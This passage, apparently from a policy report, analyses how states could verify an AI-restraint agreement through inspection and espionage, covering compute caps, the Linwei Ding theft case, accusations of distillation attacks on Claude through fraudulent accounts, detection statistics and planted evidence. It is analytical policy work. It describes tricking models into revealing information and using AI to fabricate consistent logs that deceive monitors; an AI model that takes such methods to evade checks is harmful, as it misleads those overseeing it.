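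Even a good tip may not lead to an inspection. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish institute for nuclear disarmament, notes that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. It proposes that unusual readings from AI chips trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would help at declared sites, but an undeclared site has no agreed sensors, so someone would have to discover it first.

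According to Baker and colleagues, a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a state that cheats will choose the violation least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites, but chip tracking would expose only 20 per cent of hidden sites. A state that cheats would then use a hidden site, and its chance of being caught would be about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed in the earlier repeated game even without theft. If intelligence services independently found 15 per cent of hidden sites, the combined chance would rise to 32 per cent. That would be enough if the spying caused no losses. If the spying reduced each state's payoff by 0.5 per period while the agreement lasted and stopped when it ended, the required chance would be 33 per cent, and the agreement would narrowly fail.

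Baker and colleagues therefore keep national intelligence as one of their six layers, and would let it contribute to every part of verification. Past arms control also combined inspection with intelligence. The Alva Myrdal Centre's measure of how demanding verification was in 31 arms control agreements includes provisions on satellites and other national technical means, as well as features such as the inspectors' access and independence.

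If the inspections worked, intelligence services could concentrate on what inspectors cannot see. They would look for undeclared data centres, smuggled chips and secret factories, and try to learn whether a government planned to leave the agreement. They would also have to give inspectors enough evidence to justify a visit. The services could do most of this work without accessing the servers that hold the best models, though the developers would have no proof that they had stayed out.

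## Whether checking compliance can be separated from stealing

Whether intelligence services can check a rival's compliance without accessing its best models depends on the rule they are checking. A few numbers or an address can reveal a breach of some rules, and these are of little use to a thief. Other rules restrict the research itself, and a spy can hardly check those without reading it.

### Three rules and the least evidence of a breach

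| Rule | Least evidence that would show a breach | Is the evidence worth stealing? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training computation | Number and speed of the chips, how busy they were, length of the run | Hardly |
| Ban on undeclared runs | Address of a site missing from the declarations, and a sign that its chips trained a model | No, though it would help a saboteur |
| Ban on fully automated AI research | Records of who chose, designed and interpreted the experiments | Yes, except in extreme cases |

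Suppose a rule caps any one training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and in practice runs them at 40 per cent of that speed (their utilisation). A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it uses 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶), or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the cap. It would break the cap if it ran for more than about 145 days. Checking compliance here requires only the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run.

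A spy could check compliance with even less information. At full speed, the same chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the run breaks the cap only if utilisation is above 64 per cent. The spy needs to know only whether utilisation exceeded that level, which is of very little use to a thief.

The spy could also calculate the total from the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens it was trained on. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens give the same 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These two numbers are just as short, but developers have more reason to hide them, because a competitor could use them to decide how large a model to build and how much data to train it on. Many recent models use only some of their weights on each token, so for those the spy would also need to know the fraction, which is another design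 secret. A monitor who wants to take as little as possible should therefore estimate the total from chips and days.

One line is easy to fake, so a careful spy would look for other evidence, which need not come from anywhere near the model. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the site would draw 28 megawatts, so its electricity bills should show about 60 gigawatt-hours of use over the 90 days. The spy could also check the invoices for the chips.

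A spy checking compliance with a ban on undeclared runs can ignore almost everything about the model. If developers must declare every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same 20,000 chips would pass the threshold in about 35 hours, so the spy wouldn't need to measure the run precisely. Power readings might be enough to show that training took place, because the chips in a training run tend to work and pause together, whereas demand from customers rises and falls through the day. But an operator can smooth out its power use, and a technician's account would be better evidence.

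Proving a breach may take very little evidence, but finding that evidence can require a broad search. An intelligence service might search the files of a dozen companies to discover one hidden run, and it would see far more than it needed to prove the breach. This is awkward for a state that complies, because the spies never find what they are looking for and have no obvious point at which to stop.

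A ban on fully automated AI research, which would cover the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, is the hardest of the three to check. Laboratories would presumably still let AI systems suggest experiments and write code under supervision, so a laboratory would breach the ban by ending human supervision of that work.

Simple totals could expose an extreme lack of human supervision. If a laboratory has 200 researchers and runs 10,000 experiments a week, the researchers have an average of 48 minutes per experiment in a 40-hour week. At 200,000 experiments a week, they have less than two and a half minutes, which is too little time to supervise much. These totals reveal the scale of the laboratory's work but none of its methods. However, they might not reveal a lack of supervision if the laboratory runs fewer, larger experiments, or has people approve the AI's plans without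 reading them. To check whether researchers are supervising the AI, the spy has to see what it proposed, what the researcher changed, and why, which would also reveal the laboratory's ideas.

A monitor would want a random sample of this record, to see how the laboratory usually works, while a thief would want the experiments that succeeded. If one experiment in 100 produces a valuable insight, a random sample of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance of including one. An agreement could require inspectors to choose at random, but a hacker who can read the records of any 20 experiments can presumably choose the 20 most valuable.

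Governments could replace the ban with a rule that is easier to check, such as requiring a named person to approve every experiment above a certain size. An outsider could then check the approvals without seeing the experiments. But a person can approve a plan without understanding it, so a laboratory could obey this rule and still automate its research almost completely.

### What a limit on outgoing data can protect

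Model weights are much larger than most compliance evidence, so a limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights while still letting the evidence through. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes. If a developer lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the system that holds them, a thief using the whole connection would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. Compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, would still leave the thief needing 500 days. A line giving the number of chips, their utilisation and the number of days takes up perhaps 100 bytes and could be sent at the same rate in less than a hundredth of a second.

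A strict limit on outgoing data would therefore let a developer protect its weights from hackers without hiding a breach of the cap from them. In the repeated game, the limit would lower k, the amount of theft that comes with each unit of detection. Supporters of MAIM want rivals to see each other's projects but do not want weights to spread, so they could support the limit even if they opposed the rest of SL5. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the developer would also need guards and searches.

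An algorithmic insight may fit in a paragraph, so a limit on how much data can leave won't protect it. This also makes the ban on automated research hard to check without enabling theft. The evidence of a breach and the ideas worth stealing are in the same files and are about the same size, so a data limit either lets both out or stops both.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is a rare public record of what one insider could take. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from other chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together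 as a supercomputer. The trade secrets the department lists do not include model weights. As plain text, at 2.5 kilobytes a page, the pages would total about 5 megabytes. Ding could have uploaded them in about seven minutes even under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, though diagrams would have taken longer.

While working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated for Zhisuan in November 2023: "We have experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform." Prosecutors said an intern used his badge while he was promoting the company in China, so that he would seem to be at the office. He also applied to a government programme in Shanghai that recruits technical talent.

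In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property.

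Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the crime. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

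On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital, but MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the ministry's claim that China's achievements in AI have "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets.

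Nothing in the case suggests that anyone asked Ding to monitor Google. But if the United States had accepted a cap on training runs in 2022 and China had wanted to check it, Ding could probably have found out how many chips Google put into one run and for how long, because he worked on its supercomputing infrastructure. Even the boast about a ten-thousand-card platform would have been useful, since 10,000 cards like the chips in the earlier example could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, well below a cap of 10²⁶. Ding could have passed this on in a sentence. The 2,000 pages explain how to build and run such a machine, which a monitor does not need to know.

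He might also have noticed a large run that Google had failed to declare. He would probably have been a poor source on automated research, because that takes someone who works closely with the researchers and so knows the algorithmic insights too. For the other two rules, a foreign service could recruit an electrician or someone in the purchasing department, who would know little worth stealing. An engineer like Ding is a riskier source for the developer, because his job gave him both the knowledge of the chips that would make him a good source on compliance with a cap and access to the designs.

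### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies can also acquire some of the abilities of American models without hackers or insiders, by asking the models questions and training their own on the answers. The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

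Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. Outsiders cannot check its records, and it has its own interests, since it competes with these companies and cites their conduct as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, although Google did not explicitly name those responsible.

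On 23 April, the White House science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, took up the accusation in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricked the models into revealing proprietary information. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

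In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published more detailed charges in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named and said that the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the campaigns were conducted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies allege government awareness, not direction. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the charges as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

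A more substantial reply is that distillation is common practice, and the accusers largely accept this. Anthropic writes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The three agencies call the technique legitimate and useful. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tougher measures against Chinese distillers, notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for distillation and that the Allen Institute for AI used it to develop an open model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits for training on other people's copyrighted work.

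The complaint is therefore about permission, concealment and scale. Companies that use false accounts to get round a ban on their country have broken the seller's terms. It is less clear whether they have stolen anything, since Anthropic ordinarily sells Claude's answers. But the seller may lose much more than the price of the answers if a competitor can use them to avoid years of work.

Nobody knows how large it is. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute, that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of that would be orders of magnitude larger than the set of about 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, but the three companies did not take equal shares. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges,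 and MiniMax for most of the rest. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it got between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set.

CNAS also accepts that analysts cannot measure how much distillation has improved Chinese models. They would have to train the same model twice, with and without answers from American models, and they lack the data to do it. CNAS infers that distillation must be worthwhile, because capable companies in a very competitive market would not otherwise do it. This inference is reasonable, but it does not show how far behind the Chinese companies would be without distillation.

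Distillation would also weaken a cap on computation. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token it produces, so one with a trillion weights would use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write 400 billion tokens. That is less than 1 per cent of a 10²⁶ cap, and the computation would run on the American company's chips. A state could improve its models this way and use almost none of its own allowance. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover the origin of training data as well as the amount of computation, and monitors would need to know much more about what each developer trained on.

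### When testing a model becomes copying it

Governments also test foreign models by asking them questions and recording the answers. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release, with the developers' permission.

American testers can download the weights that several leading Chinese companies publish and test those models on their own computers. Chinese testers cannot do this with Claude, and Anthropic does not sell them access. If the Chinese government wanted to check whether Claude exceeded an agreed limit on dangerous skills, its testers would have to use a false name or a reseller, and Anthropic might not be able to tell them from distillers.

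The most obvious difference between testing a model and collecting its answers as training data is the number of queries. A test on 19 benchmarks, with 500 questions in each and five attempts at every question, takes 47,500 queries. A tester would gain little useful precision by asking many more. The statistical uncertainty in a score (its standard error) is at most 50/√n percentage points, where n is the number of independent questions. That is 1.6 points with 1,000 questions, 0.5 points with 10,000, and 0.05 points with a million. A developer collecting training data may well want all million answers.

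A test of hacking skill might involve 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 200 exchanges per attempt, for a total of 200,000 exchanges. As a rough guide, testing could explain up to a few hundred thousand exchanges. It is not a plausible explanation for MiniMax's 13 million, which concentrated on coding and tool use. DeepSeek's 150,000 are within the range that testing could explain, so they are harder to judge without looking at the content of the queries.

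A tester wants to know whether the model can find an answer, and usually already has that answer or another way to grade the response, while a distiller wants the answer itself. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's queries asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a completed answer, and to grade other answers against a set of criteria. The reasoning requests produce training examples, and the grading requests let Claude score another model's answers during training. Neither kind is much use for finding out whether Claude can do something dangerous, though someone studying how Claude reasons might also ask it to write out its reasoning. Testers also tend to repeat a fixed set of tasks, while distillers want many different ones. Anthropic describes variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

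Some of the other warning signs are much less helpful for telling compliance checks from theft. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several from the three agencies' advisory, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. An automated compliance test would look the same until it finished. CNAS suggests watching for users who switch to new models as soon as they come out, as MiniMax did within 24 hours, but a government checking compliance would also want to test a new model on the first day. False names and hidden locations show that users are hiding, but not whether they are checking compliance or stealing.

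Defences against distillers could also mislead a foreign government. The three agencies advise companies to give suspected distillers varied or weakened answers, or to switch them to less capable models, without telling them. If a company mistook Chinese testers for distillers and did this, the testers would measure a weaker model than other customers use. Beijing could then wrongly conclude that the company was keeping to a limit on dangerous skills. The agencies do advise companies to inform legitimate researchers, but covert testers cannot ask to be treated as legitimate researchers without revealing themselves.

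The two governments could avoid much of this by giving each other's testers registered accounts, with a limit on the number of queries and no secret changes to the answers. The limit would reduce the problem of copying but not eliminate it. Lambert's estimate implies 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, so even the 47,500 queries in the earlier example would produce about 0.5 to 1.2 billion tokens, or 7 to 19 per cent of the set DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. The testers could promise to keep the scores and delete the answers, but the developer could not check that they had. The confidential tests described earlier avoid this problem by releasing only the result, though they require more cooperation than an ordinary account.

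## How well espionage detects violations

The harm that spying does to an agreement is tolerable only if spies catch enough violations in time and rarely accuse a state that is complying. No one has yet tested this under an AI agreement, so the evidence comes from older weapons and from how well American agencies have followed Chinese laboratories so far.

### Germ weapons, Iraq and Fordow

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans developing and producing such weapons but provides for no routine inspections, so other governments had to rely on their intelligence services to detect violations. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Moscow blamed tainted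 meat, and some Western scientists thought this plausible.

The West grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for more than fourteen years, and tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme. Western services got their best information from Pasechnik, whom they had not recruited as an agent. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, reached the United States in 1992 and later described the programme in *Biohazard* (1999), under the name Ken Alibek. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas give a full history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

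American intelligence agencies reported weapons in Iraq that did not exist. They judged in a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. On biological weapons they relied heavily on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and claimed to have worked on mobile germ laboratories. German intelligence passed on his reports but largely kept American officers away from him. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented his account to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the United States invaded Iraq in March.

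The Iraq Survey Group searched the country afterwards and reported in 2004 that it had found no significant stockpiles. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons. In 2011, Curveball admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made his story up.

The analysts had some reason to fear missing a weapons programme because, as Baker notes, Iraq had once nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. According to the commission, analysts then treated the absence of evidence as a sign of Iraqi concealment. Inspectors on the ground were more accurate. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

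Espionage succeeded in detecting Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before it began operating. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the plant on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had realised that Western intelligence knew. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders exposed it publicly, and American officials said they had been following it for several years. The agency reported in November that the plant was meant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges and that none was in place when inspectors visited. Iran began enriching uranium there only around the end of 2011, so other governments had more than two years to respond.

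Three cases are too few to show how often spies are right, and they could not include a violation that nobody discovered. Baker's wider review of nuclear arms control has the same limit, but it offers fairly encouraging evidence about spies and inspectors working together. The strongest systems he examined have no known major failures, and they caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. An earlier system, built around declared nuclear sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, but the secret programmes were abandoned or discovered before they produced a weapon. Inspectors looking for secret sites depend partly on tips that intelligence agencies choose to give them.

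A spy watching an AI developer would have much less time. Fordow took years to build, whereas the 100-megawatt site described earlier could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about forty days. If a report took two months to arrive and be confirmed, the other side could still retaliate, but the violator would already have the model.

### What an accusation is worth

Suppose a government's spies assess 1,000 cases, and the rival is cheating in 100 of them. The spies are fairly good, flagging 70 per cent of the cheating cases and only 10 per cent of the honest ones. They therefore flag 70 cases correctly and 90 wrongly, so the chance that the rival is cheating in a flagged case is 70/160, or about 44 per cent. If the government retaliated after every flag, it would be wrong more than half the time.

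Clean reports are much more reliable. The spies clear 30 cheats and 810 honest rivals, so a rival they clear has a chance of only about 3.6 per cent of being a cheat. Spies of this quality are therefore better at reassuring a government than at justifying an attack. The value of a flag also varies a great deal with the assumptions:

| Rivals that cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest rivals flagged | Chance that a flagged rival is cheating |
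|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| 10% | 70% | 2% | 80% |
| 1% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 70% | 10% | 88% |

A second flag from an independent source would raise the 44 per cent to about 84 per cent. But sources often turn out to be less independent, or less reliable, than they look. Powell cited four human sources for the mobile laboratories, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator.

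False alarms also reduce the amount of theft an agreement can survive. In the earlier repeated game, spies who caught 70 per cent of cheats and never accused an honest state could cost each side up to 1.29 per period before the deal failed. Now suppose they also flag an honest state 10 per cent of the time, and any flag ends the deal. If both states comply, the deal survives a period with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If one cheats, it survives with probability 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. With d at 0.8, restraint pays only if

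0.8 × (0.81 − 0.27) × (2 − c)/(1 − 0.8 × 0.81) ≥ 2,

so c can be at most 0.37. The deal would also be short-lived, since two honest states would have only a 35 per cent chance of getting through five periods without a false accusation.

Both numbers improve if governments wait for two independent flags before they act. They would then catch 49 per cent of cheats and accuse an honest state 1 per cent of the time. The deal could survive a c of up to 0.86, and the chance of five periods without a false accusation would be 90 per cent. But a second channel into the rival's laboratories may let governments steal as much as the first does.

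### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. According to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, later said that the 18 American intelligence organisations were "caught off guard". More than a week after the release, Warner was still asking whether the model was as powerful as DeepSeek claimed. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that somebody had suggested to him that China might be lying.

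Outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies knew, because most of their work is classified. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, cites reports that some Pentagon staff were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. But senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that they had received no clear warning. The public signs included admiring profiles of DeepSeek in Chinese media since 2023, which described its offices and its ambition to build human-level AI, and several pieces by the American research firm SemiAnalysis.

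The surprise was also limited to which laboratory caught up. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's work with national security agencies, said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the company told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later, within the estimated range. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to match it to be Chinese.

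A spy in the Chinese government might not have helped American intelligence much in anticipating DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek was not tied to the technology giants that the government knew well, and Oxford Analytica thinks the company was somewhat new to Chinese policymakers too. American intelligence would have needed a source in the company, or an analyst who read the Chinese press and understood AI.

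None of this shows that American spies would miss a violation of an agreement. DeepSeek was under no compute cap, and it published its model's weights openly. Its technical report on V3, the model on which R1 was built, gives 37 billion active weights per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is about a thirtieth of what a 10²⁶ FLOP cap would allow, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would have banned the run. The episode is stronger evidence for Arnold's worry that governments which count chips may overlook better methods.

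Detection also depends on where an agency is looking. An intelligence service has to notice a company before it can recruit anyone there, and in 2025 the American services still put most of their effort into traditional military threats. They also kept some distance from the people best placed to help them, the experts in American companies. According to the Cipher Brief article, analysts had to go through onerous bureaucratic procedures before they could approach these experts, because the agencies treated such conversations as foreign intelligence collection.

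### What each side knows in 2026

In July 2025, Warner said that American agencies had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and that their penetration of Chinese technology companies was "still quite low". There have been signs of improvement since then. In February 2026, a senior administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

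This is close to what a government would need to enforce a restraint agreement, which is to know before a model comes out who trained it, where and on which chips. The rule here was an American export control, not a mutual promise, but violations of either would be detected in similar ways. The evidence is thin, though. One unnamed official made the claim and would not say how the government had found out. The Information had already reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips for its next model, so the secret sources may have added only the location. Reuters also expected the model as soon as the following week, but DeepSeek did not preview V4, presumably the same model, until April.

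By September, American agencies were describing how individual Chinese laboratories trained their models. In a joint advisory on distillation, they claimed that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026. Help Net Security reports that the agencies also disputed the $5.6 million that DeepSeek was said to have spent on training, because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Much of this information may come from the records of the American companies that received the queries, in which case it is weak evidence of how well the agencies can see inside a Chinese laboratory. The correction about cost also came more than a year and a half after DeepSeek published the figure.

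Chinese developers could still surprise Silicon Valley in 2026, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, which one ranking put third in the world in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Outsiders know least about models that Chinese companies have not released. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez, a director at the security firm TrustedSec, says the true gap between the two countries could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The CIA seems to accept that it needs to catch up. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September that the agency needed different targets and more technical staff because much of the relevant information was in private companies, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*.

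Large buildings are easier to track. In June 2025, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project published the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres. A government could presumably compile a list at least as good, though secret sites are the most likely to be missing from any such list.

There is less public evidence of what China knows about American laboratories. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a report that hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to enter several American agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. China routinely denies such accusations. The article also mentions security reviews that found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models vulnerable to state-backed hackers, although Anthropic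 said that RAND had carried them out without access to its systems. These reports concern what Chinese spies could reach, but do not show what Beijing has learned or whether it would recognise a violation.

Good information may not reassure a government that already suspects its rival of hiding something. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that many Americans are still shaken by DeepSeek and fear a secret Chinese advantage that the tests do not capture. Officials who share this fear would treat a clean report from their spies as the Iraq analysts treated missing evidence, as a sign of concealment, and the 3.6 per cent calculated above would not reassure them.

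### How many people know

A violation may become known because someone leaks it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about it has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. This is lower than the 2 per cent used earlier for a programme that protects people who report violations. If n people know, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is 76 per cent for 287 people, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, and 14 per cent for 30 people.

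In the repeated game, a deal needed at least a 25 per cent chance of catching a cheat, even if the spies stole nothing and raised no false alarms. At this leak rate, a secret shared by 58 people would have just enough chance of leaking to meet that minimum. If only 30 people knew, other kinds of spying would need an independent detection chance of about 13 per cent to make up the difference. These figures generously count every leak as a detection, although the information would still have to reach the other government and be believed.

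People in one laboratory also share managers, guards and fears, so their decisions to talk are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone is too frightened to talk, and that otherwise each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking. The average rate is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of a leak from 287 people falls from 76 to 47 per cent. For 30 people it hardly changes, falling from 14 to 13 per cent. A large staff is therefore less of a safeguard in a country that can intimidate everyone at once.

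The Soviet programme suggests how unlikely insiders can be to leak. If just 1,000 of its workers had understood its purpose and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of telling the West, a leak would have been more than 99 per cent certain. Yet no senior insider revealed its true scale for over fourteen years. Strict secrecy, the difficulty of leaving the country and the fear of punishment must have made each worker's chance of leaking far lower.

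### Automation, secrecy and planted evidence

AI may soon do much of the work that now requires people who could disclose it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it added that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These are the companies' claims about their own work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure.

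If a team of 287 shrank by 26 per cent, 212 people would remain, and the chance of a leak would fall only from 76 to 65 per cent. An 80 per cent cut would leave 57 people and a 25 per cent chance of a leak, about the minimum the repeated game requires. But a company whose AI writes 80 per cent of its code need not dismiss 80 per cent of its staff, because it may give them more to do. Automation matters most to a state that wants to cheat, because it lets a small secret team do work that used to need a large one.

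The remaining staff may also know less. A researcher who designed an experiment can explain it to a spy from memory, but one who only approved an AI's plan may remember little beyond the result. The details would be in the AI's instructions and records, so foreign intelligence services would have more reason to hack the laboratory, and detecting violations would involve more theft. The usual ways of recruiting spies, such as exploiting debt or homesickness, do not work on AI agents. But hackers might trick or tamper with an agent, which could have seen far more of the project than any employee.

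Even an honest insider may be unable to tell whether a laboratory has broken the rules. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that no similar evidence will reveal a superintelligent AI, and that neither side is likely to know exactly when AI has begun to improve itself. If an agreement bans fully automated research, a laboratory's own staff may disagree about when the ban was broken.

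Secrecy has a similar effect without any automation. Hundreds of engineers can work on a training run without knowing whether their government declared it. If only 30 of the 287 people who know about the run also know that it is undeclared, the chance that someone reports the violation is 14 per cent. Biopreparat's civilian cover worked in much the same way. An AI developer can hide a violation more easily, because an illegal training run looks the same to an engineer as a legal one. Secrecy is less effective against the electricians and suppliers who build the site, because a large cluster needs them however few researchers use it.

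A state can also feed its rival's spies false information. The American official who described DeepSeek's Blackwell chips expected the company to remove technical signs of the chips from its model. AI could make more elaborate deception easier, for instance by writing months of consistent logs and staff messages for a training run that never happened. The Modern War Institute essay describes how AI might splice fake images into satellite feeds and imitate key officials. Deception can also produce false alarms. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had maintained some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

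Suppose that one rival in ten cheats, and that spies flag 70 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of honest rivals. If planted evidence cuts the share of cheats they flag to 30 per cent, the chance that a flagged rival is a cheat is only 25 per cent, and the chance that a cleared rival is a cheat rises from 3.6 to 8 per cent. In the repeated game, spies this inaccurate could not sustain restraint if any flag ended the deal, even if they stole nothing.

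## How a target interprets an intrusion and responds

A state that arms to defend itself can frighten its neighbours, who arm too, and all of them end up less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that hacking creates the same problem. States break into foreign networks partly to protect their own, and a state that discovers an intrusion may take it for the start of an attack.

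### Why the same access looks like an attack

Buchanan argues that a state that wants to be able to disable a rival's network in a crisis has to get in long beforehand, study the system and perhaps test its code on a replica. The state may never use this ability, but a rival that finds the intruder cannot know whether the state will.

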